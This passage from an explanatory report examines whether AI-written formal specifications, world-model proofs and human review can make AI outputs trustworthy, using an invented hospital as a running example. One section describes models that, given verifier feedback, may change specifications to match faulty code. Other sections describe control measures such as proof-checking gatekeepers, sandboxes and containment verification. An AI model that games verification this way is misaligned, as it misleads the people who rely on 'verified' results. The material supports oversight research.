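The 1.9% needs careful interpretation because, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, a missing reference does not show that a specification is empty. Their check rejects a useful postcondition written directly into the program, such as r = 2 × x, and accepts a named definition that is always true. The 5.3% is the safer figure, because a program with no postcondition has no proof about its result. They tested only one model and did not vary the prompt, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

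Next they tried their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose postcondition fails the reference check. They used it to write Rust programs and ran hidden tests on those in which every component had a proof. On one collection, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%), and on problems from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

Bad specifications may not explain all of these failures. The translation from Dafny to Rust might contain a bug, the testing software might give the program the wrong input, or the expected answer might be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues do not say which cause is most common.

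A program that passes its tests doesn't necessarily have a good specification either. The other 1,316 VeriContest programs had complete proofs and passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues compared the programs' preconditions with reference versions and ran their postconditions on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 programs (41%) passed every check. The rest seem to work, but their specifications might not have ruled out a broken program. Some of them may have failed only because of a harmless difference in the precondition.

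### Whether models write faithful specifications

The problem also occurs outside Dafny. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, examined 14,936 specifications for short Java methods, all of which a verifier had accepted. Language models wrote most of them and two older tools wrote the rest. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code, so the verifier had checked a different program.

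Misu and colleagues then tested each specification against five correct runs of the method. They also altered the outputs, for example by adding 1 to a number, and checked whether the postcondition rejected them. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones. This share is approximate, since the test matched the judgement of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications.

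One method in the collection swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A model wrote a postcondition that required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q". The model's precondition excluded "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The verifier accepted both conditions, although the postcondition was too weak and the precondition too strong.

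Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest acceptance rate, at 94.2% on one collection, but only 2% of the specifications it attempted there met the three-quarters standard. Houdini starts with a large set of candidate statements and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier assumes that preconditions hold, so it never refutes them, and contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input. If the dose cap had the precondition "w is above 10 and below 5", no weight would meet it, so a verifier could prove anything about the results.

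All these tests used code that was known to be correct. People verify code because they don't know whether it is correct, and a model that sees wrong code may write a specification that matches the faults. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. They gave each model the requirement and the program without saying whether the program was correct. Verifying a wrong program against a faithful specification should fail.

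Wang and colleagues tested three models. For each, they could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. They could not classify 303 of the specifications from GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three, often because the specifications were too complex for the automatic checks, so its true share may be higher.

Most of the unfaithful specifications did not let a wrong program through, because verification failed for some other reason. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 33 of the 903 wrong programs. In 27 of these cases the specification matched the program's mistake, and in the other six it was too weak. The verifier also accepted 126 of the 500 correct programs, so 79% of the 159 accepted programs were correct, compared with 36% of all the programs. Acceptance was therefore informative, but a reader who saw the word "verified" would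 expect a much higher share to be correct.

The acceptance rate can even be higher for less useful specifications. One correct program counts the cells in a growing diamond pattern with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. A wrong formula copied the same way would also have been proved, because the proof shows only that the code matches a copy of itself. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it described how the pattern grows at each step. This was closer to what the user asked for, but the verifier couldn't prove that it matched the formula. Across the 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5 produced 183 accepted specifications from the code alone and 126 from the code and requirement together.

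Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's error messages. For the wrong programs, the number of faithful specifications rose from 220 to 291 with GPT-5.4-mini but fell from 256 to 251 with GPT-5.5. The researchers suggest that the messages can push a model towards describing what the faulty program does. A fall of five is too small to establish this, but the explanation is plausible, because a model can remove an error message by changing the specification to match the program.

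Some low scores in this field reflect the difficulty of measuring fidelity. Yang and colleagues ran specifications written by human experts through the part of their test that uses correct outputs. Only 30.49% passed, because the model that had to supply the proofs often failed. The best model's score of 28.05% therefore doesn't show how far that model was behind the experts.

### How to test a specification, and what the tests miss

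In mutation testing, a tester makes small changes to a program and checks whether the verifier rejects the changed version. When a proposed dose is above the limit of m × w, the postcondition of the hospital's dose cap requires only that the result not exceed that limit. If a tester changes the program to return zero instead of the limit in such cases, the verifier still accepts it. A patient weighing 70 kg, whose limit is 1,050 mg, would then receive nothing if a doctor proposed 1,100 mg. The mutation exposes a gap in the specification, although the original proof was correct.

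Mutation testing can't expose a misunderstanding that the program and the specification share. If both apply a daily limit to each dose, the verifier may reject every altered program while a patient on three doses a day still gets three times the limit.

The scores can also mislead. Misu and colleagues examined an existing mutation score on 55 specifications. Only 27% of the rejections came from a postcondition that ruled out the altered program. Another 32% occurred because the verifier ran out of time, and the rest came from other failures in the altered code.

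Mutations can also help train models to write better specifications. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) trained models on specifications that held for correct programs and rejected altered ones. Before this training, an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.63 for writing conditions that held on correct runs but 0.26 for conditions that caught faults. Training improved both scores across the models they tried.

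A simpler method is to run the postcondition on outputs that people already know to be right or wrong. For a proposed dose of 1,100 mg, a weight of 70 kg and a limit of 15 mg per kilogram, the right result is 1,050 mg. The dose cap's postcondition accepts 1,050 and rejects 1,100, as it should, but it also accepts 0 and 1,049. The hospital can fix this by also requiring the result to equal m × w when the proposed dose is higher than m × w.

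This feedback helps AI systems too. Misu and colleagues gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and measured the results on examples the agent had not seen. The share of its specifications that met the three-quarters standard rose from 60% to 75% on one collection and from 25% to 41% on a sample of another. Anthropic's Claude Code also improved, but its acceptance rate on the same sample fell from 68% to 45%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

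Running examples covers only the inputs somebody tried, and testing the postcondition does not check the precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote by hand a specification that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one in their tests, but whose precondition excluded all the inputs the program had to handle. They do not know how often models produce such a specification. Misu and colleagues' method would detect this flaw because it scores preconditions separately.

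Some benchmarks instead compare the model's specification with an expert's version that the model never sees. A tool then searches for a proof that the two are equivalent. A proof is strong evidence, but failure to find one is inconclusive. In one case that Nair and colleagues examined, the model's specification required the result to equal x + y, and the expert's required result − x − y to equal 0. The two are equivalent, but the tool found no proof.

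The reference can also be wrong. For a program that calculates the area of a triangle, the model correctly required the result to be half the base times the height. The benchmark's reference had a misplaced condition and constrained the result only when the base was zero, so it would accept 999 as the area for a base of 2 and a height of 3. The model's version was better, but it earned no credit for equivalence.

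Hidden references are useful for comparing models, but they offer little to a hospital with a new task. If the hospital already had an expert's specification that it trusted, it would use that one.

None of these methods would have caught the patient's weight in pounds, because each takes the weight it receives as correct.

### When a short specification is easier to review

A natural reply is that people have to review something, and a short specification is easier to review than a long program. Sometimes this is clearly right. The whole-number square root of N is the number r for which

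r² ≤ N < (r + 1)²

A fast program for finding r may be long and hard to follow, but someone who trusts the verifier needs to understand only this line. That leaves much less to understand, because r is much easier to describe than to compute.

The dose cap's specification is no easier to review than its program. Once the gap in the specification is closed, it requires the result to be the proposed dose if that is within the limit, and the limit otherwise. This is the program in different notation, so a reviewer who overlooks a mistake in one will probably overlook it in the other.

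Reusing a specification also reduces the review needed per output. If a pharmacist and a programmer spend a day reviewing the specification for the assistant's medication tables, their work covers 10,000 drafts a month. But if an AI system writes a new specification for every program, somebody has to review each specification.

Even a short specification can be wrong, as the triangle example shows. Yang and colleagues spent several person-weeks writing and cross-checking their 164 reference specifications, and still don't claim they are all correct. A specification can also look shorter than it is, because the reader has to check every definition it uses. But Yang and colleagues found that specifications with well-chosen definitions were shorter and easier to read than ones that spelled everything out.

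The reviewer also needs to understand both the notation and the subject. The hospital's pharmacist knows that the limit applies to a whole day but may not be able to read Dafny, and the programmer, who can, may not know about the daily limit. The programmer can show the pharmacist a worked example in which the specification allows a 70 kg patient to receive 1,050 mg three times in one day. The pharmacist can then spot the mistake without reading the formula.

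## Whether proofs can cover effects in the world

The dose cap would have protected the patient if the nurse had entered the weight in kilograms, but no proof about the program could show that she would. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing such facts into a mathematical model of the world and proving that an AI system is safe according to that model. Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough model, and whether they are right depends on what the system can affect.

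### The argument and its premises

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, according to the model. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs, such as a patient's weight to a drug dose. The model could let it also relate the dose to an outcome, such as the amount of drug in the patient's blood.

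The argument is easiest to examine in its strictest form, as a statement about sets. Let W be every course of events that could really follow from the system's outputs, M every course of events that the model allows, S every one that the specification permits, and H every one that harms somebody. The premises are:

- W ⊆ M: the model leaves out nothing that could happen.
- S ∩ H = ∅: the specification permits nothing harmful.
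- M ⊆ S: everything the model allows satisfies the specification.

It follows that W ∩ H = ∅, so nothing that could really happen harms anybody.

The verifier proves only M ⊆ S. The other two premises concern the world and what people count as harm, so they need other evidence.

### Why the model need not be exact

Dalrymple and colleagues want a model that is, where feasible, a conservative over-approximation, which allows everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't. The model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, because a system that is safe in all the cases the model allows is also safe in the real ones.

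Suppose an AI system at the invented hospital controls the cooling of a medicine fridge to save electricity, and the medicines must stay below 8 °C. Nobody can predict when the nurses will open the door. The model therefore assumes only that the fridge starts each hour at 5 °C or less, that nurses hold the door open for at most ten minutes an hour, and that an open door warms the fridge by at most 0.2 °C a minute. The verifier accepts a cooling setting if it stops the fridge warming while the door is shut and brings it back to 5 °C by the end of the hour. The highest possible temperature is then

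5 + 10 × 0.2 = 7 °C

whatever the nurses do within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in this way. The model lists what people might do without saying how likely each action is, and the proof has to cover every action on the list.

The model also leaves out nearly everything else about the hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues say how much detail a model needs depends on the specification and the context of use. A model of the surroundings can be much simpler than the AI system acting in them, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

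If someone props the fridge door open for an hour, the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a monitor that compares the fridge's readings with the model, and a trustworthy backup, such as an ordinary thermostat, that takes over when the readings don't match the model.

The guarantee can also be a probability. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the fridge's model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong in any hour, the guarantee is 97.6% for a day but only 49% for thirty days. The 0.1% has to come from measurements of real fridges, so the guarantee depends on a statistical claim as well as a proof.

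The argument for models is based on the limits of testing. A million safe miles by a self-driving car are evidence about the next million only if other drivers keep behaving the same way, and they may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced failures to under 0.4% a decade. Engineers achieved this without a complete physics of steel, but their calculations led to low failure rates, not proofs that no bridge would fall.

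### Incomplete science and poor data

Andrew Dickson, an early critic of the proposal, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive a proof. Even with the rules, a verifier would need detailed data about the starting state of every relevant part of the world. His example is NASA's Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software would not fail because of certain internal bugs, but had proved nothing about the physical landing.

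Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the 2024 paper, answers Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a claim that the temperature stays below 50 degrees doesn't require anyone to know the temperature. The fridge example supports her point about starting data, since the proof needs only an upper limit of 5 °C.

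Over-approximation helps less when people don't know what to include. The fridge's model can allow for any pattern of door-opening within its limits, but only because somebody knew that doors matter. The two sides disagree most clearly about this in the case of DNA. Dickson claims that scientists would have to simulate a whole human body to predict whether a new virus is harmful. Ammann replies that they could instead check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test is conservative, so it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

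Ammann's test is far easier than simulating a body, but it is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete and the model of each pair never misses a possible route of infection. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biology is close to meeting these conditions, because researchers still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The test also covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a poison might pass. Ammann says the wider defence system she would build on the test is too hard to build with current capabilities.

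Her example of a good simplified model has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to play matches against people. But nobody had certified how far the springs' behavior could differ from that of real rubber, so the matches don't establish that the model was sound, even though they show it was useful.

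Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification may include probabilities of harm. This fairly corrects Dickson's account of the 2024 paper, but a 1% bound on the probability of harm still requires a model that includes the most likely ways to fail.

### A gatekeeper with a list

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, instead proposes leaving the AI system unverified and putting a gatekeeper between it and its actions. The AI system must submit each proposed action with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little compute, and blocks the action if the proof fails.

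For a DNA synthesis machine, Omohundro does not propose that software should work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the property to prove would be

made(x) ⇒ x is on the list

for every sequence x. This needs a model of the machine and of how someone might tamper with it, but no model of the human body.

This answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds by proving something narrower, that the machine obeys the board. The claim that the listed sequences are harmless still depends on the board's judgement. For a synthesis machine this could still be very valuable, since a rogue AI system or a criminal couldn't order smallpox. But the 2024 paper did make the more ambitious proposal that the critics addressed. Its examples include an AI agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit.

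Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, and accepts that the buyer must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### Proof or threat modelling

Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing tool and describes himself as a supporter of formal verification. His main objection is that a world model leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

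Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such criticism that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A threat model in plain English can do that too, but a proof also provides evidence that the listed assumptions are sufficient. The proof for the dose cap showed that three facts about the weight, the limit and the nurse were enough to keep the patient safe. It did not show that a nurse might read a scale set to pounds. Someone doing threat modelling could well have thought of that, but might have missed a different assumption that the proof would have exposed.

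The two methods serve different purposes, and the dispute is partly about where to spend limited effort. A proof is probably worth having when the model it relies on has a few assumptions that engineers can measure, but Hatfield-Dodds is right that it adds little when there are hundreds and nobody can check most of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more boldly, that good models of the world must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably. That isn't enough for a safety proof, because the model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read. A proof also has to cover every route to harm, whereas an attacker needs to predict only one that works.

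### An agent with four database operations

Suppose the hospital gives an AI agent four operations on its appointments database. It can look up a free slot, book an empty slot for a patient, move a booking to an empty slot, or cancel a booking. The specification is that no slot may have two bookings. The world model consists of the tables and what each operation does to them.

The verifier has to show that if no slot has two bookings before an operation, none has two afterwards. Looking up a slot changes nothing. Booking and moving fill only empty slots, and cancelling only removes a booking. If the database starts without a double booking, no sequence of these operations can create one, even if the agent chooses them at random or deliberately tries to double-book a slot.

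*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of this kind for PocketFlow, a small software framework for building AI agents. The paper models the AI as a procedure whose contents are left unspecified and which may return any action of the permitted type, so the proof holds whatever the AI does, as does the proof for the hospital's permission rule. The proof shows that a simplified machine obeys the safety policy for every sequence of actions, and that every step of the detailed model of the framework corresponds to a step of the simplified machine.

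The proof depends on everything the agent does to the outside world passing through the verified interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. They advise also running the framework inside a conventional sandbox, because the operating system beneath it is unverified. Copy Fail, for example, a recently disclosed flaw in Linux, had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

In the database, W ⊆ M is a reasonable premise because engineers built the database to follow the rules in the model. The starting data are available because software can read every table. The specification is clear, and the verifier can handle it. The guarantee is real but narrow, because the proof covers only the rules in the specification. The agent can still book a patient with a bad knee into the eye clinic if no rule forbids it, and the proof doesn't cover whether the patient turns up.

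### An assistant that advises a patient

Suppose a patient at home tells the hospital's assistant that she forgot her morning blood-pressure tablet. The assistant replies that she should take it now, unless the next one is nearly due. For simplicity, the specification requires only that she never takes two tablets at once.

She may do what the message says, misread it and take two tablets to catch up, or ask her sister and follow her sister's advice instead. A model that allows everything a patient might do includes taking two tablets at once, so the verifier rejects the message. It would also reject every other message, and even the option of sending no message, because she might take two tablets in any case. If the hospital removes that behaviour from the model, the verifier accepts the message, but the model leaves out something that could happen.

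The premise that fails is W ⊆ M. The hospital can have a model that covers everything she might do or one that allows useful advice, but not one that does both. The specification was clear, and the verifier gave the right answer for each model.

None of the usual remedies restores the proof:

- The hospital could measure how often patients take a double dose after such a message. It would then have a statistical guarantee about similar patients, with no certainty about this one.
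- It could limit only the extra harm compared with sending nothing. But the model would then have to show how the message changes what she does, which is exactly what nobody knows.
- A backup controller can take over a fridge, but it can't recover tablets that she has already swallowed.
- Clinicians could approve a fixed set of replies, and a program could provably send nothing else. This is Omohundro's list again, and the claim that the replies are safe would come from the clinicians.

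A realistic specification would add to the difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful" advice is hard to define, because the harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. Measurable substitutes for harm can also stop tracking it once a system optimises for them. The 2024 paper nevertheless lists a medical agent among its examples. The agent's specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model covers the human body and the patient's environment. That specification is written in ordinary language, and nobody has such a world model.

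Ammann largely concedes this case. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or well suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their actions average out over a large group. She recommends it for fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. One commenter on her reply complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but near-future AI in general when arguing that they are needed. That complaint seems fair, because showing that proofs work for a grid gives no reason to expect them to work for a general-purpose assistant.

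### What researchers have built and funded

Power grids, warehouses and supply chains lie between the database and the patient, and commenters still disagree about whether proofs can cover them. The same commenter calls the claim that useful and sound over-approximations are feasible "risible" and the programme "vaporware". Another considers this unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

More recent research documents describe the world model as unfinished work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and notes that they "remain challenging to construct". Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, observes that methods for verifying an agent while it learns either fail to scale or assume an accurate model or known dynamics. In his example,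 a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that use that route. Delgrange proposes that the robot keep measuring how reliable its model is in each area and treat the shortcut as uncertified. He has not yet tested this research agenda as a whole.

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

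ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it did so because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that work to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann is now the programme's director and Dalrymple its technical adviser.

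The programme's applications also changed. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. A new call, open until 1 July 2026, invited teams to build and verify security-critical software or to attack it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

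ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that proofs about physical systems are impossible. But it removed a round of projects that could have tested this. The first-round projects continue, and Ammann still hopes the work will extend to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

The best-documented result so far comes from a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, led by the start-up HASH. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for AI, which it is now building and testing with companies. ARIA does not report a safety guarantee for any supply chain in operation, and the May 2026 thesis still describes demonstrations on important real systems as a goal for the programme before it ends in late 2027.

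The main precedent in the thesis is HACMS, an older software programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. This is good evidence that proofs can keep attackers out of a helicopter's software, but not that they can show the helicopter will land safely.

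## What human review is, and what rules ask of it

No usable specification covers the narrative of a discharge summary, so the hospital has to rely on a person to judge it. But "human review" can refer to several different jobs, and most of those jobs can't stop an incorrect summary from reaching the patient.

### Approving, monitoring, auditing and answering for the result

Human review, in the strict sense, means that a person approves each output, as when a doctor reads each draft and signs it before it leaves the ward. At five minutes a draft, the hypothetical hospital's 10,000 drafts a month would take about 830 hours to review, or the full-time work of five doctors.

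Someone who monitors the assistant watches it while it runs, usually through totals and alerts. She might see that one draft in ten has an empty dose field, up from one in a thousand the day before, and switch the assistant off. But she would not see a single letter with a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg.

An auditor reads a sample of letters that have already gone out. If 200 of the month's 10,000 letters are faulty and senior doctors check a sample of 300, they will find about six faulty ones. The hospital can correct those six and estimate its error rate, but about 194 faulty letters are still with patients.

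The medical director may be accountable for every letter without having read any. If a letter is wrong, she has to explain the error, put it right and bear the consequences. Accountability gives her a reason to organise the checking well, but it doesn't itself catch errors.

An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, objects to using "human review" for both approval before an action and inspection after it, because this obscures which risk each can reduce. The difference matters more with agents, because a person who approves an agent's goal at the start has not necessarily approved the databases it searches, the messages it sends or the records it changes.

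The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, lists six common forms of oversight in its 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. "Human-in-the-loop" means a person approves every decision. "Human-on-the-loop" means a person steps in periodically or when necessary, for instance when the system reports low confidence. A "human-in-command" decides how much autonomy the system has. With "AI-in-the-loop", software raises alerts and people respond to them. The other two are a kill switch and contestability, which lets customers appeal against an output.

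### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

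"Deliberate" means the organisation has given the job to particular people and trained them for it. A nurse who happens to spot a wrong dose has helped the patient, but the hospital can't rely on that happening again. Effectiveness is harder to test, because serious harms are so rare that it takes a long time to count enough of them.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people stop, change or override single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many cases and then retrain the system or change the work around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order retraining based on patients' reports.

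People in each layer need information from the others. A doctor who finds a third letter in a week with a missing penicillin allergy can correct the letter but can't fix the assistant, so she has to tell someone who can. The layers are roles, so one person may work in more than one.

Oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and must know enough about the case to continue safely. In error detection, the person notices that an output is wrong and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

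Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose the doctors leave 200 of the month's 500 faulty drafts uncorrected and also introduce a mistake into 1% of the 9,500 sound drafts. That adds 95 faulty letters, for a total of 295, so their review is much better than sending out the assistant's drafts unread, which would leave 500. But if the same doctors would produce only 250 faulty letters by writing everything themselves, there is no synergy. And if they spoiled more than about 3.2% of the sound drafts, their review would add more faulty letters than it removed.

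Gaube and colleagues also turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave a problem to the other. The template seems useful for finding such gaps, but they didn't measure whether oversight designed with it prevents more harm.

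### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that deploys it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice anomalies;
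- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a doctor can know about the bias and still accept a wrong dose recommended by the system. The powers to disregard an output and to stop the system are more concrete, because an inspector can check whether the system has controls for them.

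Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It doesn't mention time, although "support" could reasonably include it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that companies must comply by December 2027 but nobody says exactly how, or who the person should be. This is somewhat overstated, since Article 26 does describe the person, but neither article specifies what share of errors that person has to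 catch.

### Published text and Article 50(4)

Under Article 50(4), human review can instead remove a duty to disclose. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

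*Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (Gibson, 2026) reports that these rules have applied since 2 August 2026 and describes the required review as "substantive". That is a sensible reading, but the word isn't in Article 50(4), which doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

If the hospital publishes an AI-written web page about a measles outbreak, it must label the page as AI-generated unless someone reviews it and the hospital takes editorial responsibility. The rule doesn't cover a discharge summary, because the hospital sends it to a patient and a family doctor rather than publishing it.

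Under the exemption, readers can't tell whether an unlabelled page was written by a person or by an AI system and then reviewed by a person, but somebody is responsible for its content. Newspapers have long treated text from any source this way, and the trade-off is reasonable if the reviewer actually reads the page.

### Meaningful involvement in automated decisions

In data-protection law, the quality of a human review can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent or authorised by a specific law. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person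 can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities say this works only if the oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If employees routinely apply the computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

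The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an automatically calculated credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee at the lender may therefore be involved too late to make the decision a human one.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

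Most discharge summaries describe a patient's care and don't decide anything about the patient's rights. But suppose the hospital also uses an AI system to score patients for home nursing, and a manager confirms 200 scores an hour without opening any patient's file. Her confirmation is probably a token gesture, and a patient who is refused a nurse could argue that a computer made the decision.

### When a review can work

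Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong and decides when the evidence is strong enough to act. The cues must be available, and the person must notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person also needs the skill, authority and willingness to act, and a workable action to take. The Financial Stability Board similarly says that people need sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

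For someone reviewing a document, these amount to five conditions: access to the sources, enough time, competence, authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. The example below compares two invented reviewers.

| Condition | Doctor who signs 200 summaries in an hour | Doctor who sees only the AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the sources | Yes, but no time to open them | No |
| Time | 18 seconds each | Half an hour each |
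| Competence | Yes | Yes |
| Authority to refuse | Yes, on paper | Yes |
| No penalty for refusing | No, because the queue grows | Yes |

At 250 words a minute, the first doctor can read 75 words in 18 seconds. If each summary has 300 words, reading all 200 would take four hours, without opening any records. At the error rate assumed for this example, about ten of the 200 drafts are faulty. The doctor is free to refuse any of them, but if a replacement takes ten minutes to write, another 33 patients wait longer for their letters. This delay discourages her from refusing drafts, even if nobody would penalize her for it.

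Reviewers under such pressure may also use AI to do the reviewing. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. If a hospital's reviewer does the same, the signed review is one AI system's assessment of another's output.

The other doctor has plenty of time, but sees only the draft and a note from the assistant: "The dose is 50 mg, as in the patient's record." The record says 5 mg. The draft agrees with the note, so she has nothing to object to. If both doses are plausible for this drug, and the assistant writes the same kind of note for right and wrong doses, then

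P(she accepts | wrong dose) = P(she accepts | right dose)

and her review can't improve the doses. Suppose she refuses one draft in ten on a vague feeling. She then refuses 20 of the 200 drafts with a wrong dose and 980 of the 9,800 others. Of the 9,000 she accepts, 180 have a wrong dose. That is 2%, exactly the rate before she started.

Giving her more time or training would not change this, but letting her open the record would. An explanation is useful if it points to a prescription entry she can look up. Without such a pointer, it is more output from the system she is supposed to check. Gaube and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that explanations don't guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

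### The rule, the mechanism and the evidence

Suppose the hospital's policy states that a doctor reviews every summary. Mondaq calls this a stated control, and distinguishes it from the mechanism that makes it work and the evidence that the mechanism operated. At the hospital, the mechanism might be a screen that shows the record beside the draft, a rota that allows five minutes for each draft, and a colleague who takes over rejected drafts. The evidence would include which records each doctor opened, how long each review took, and what the doctor changed or rejected.

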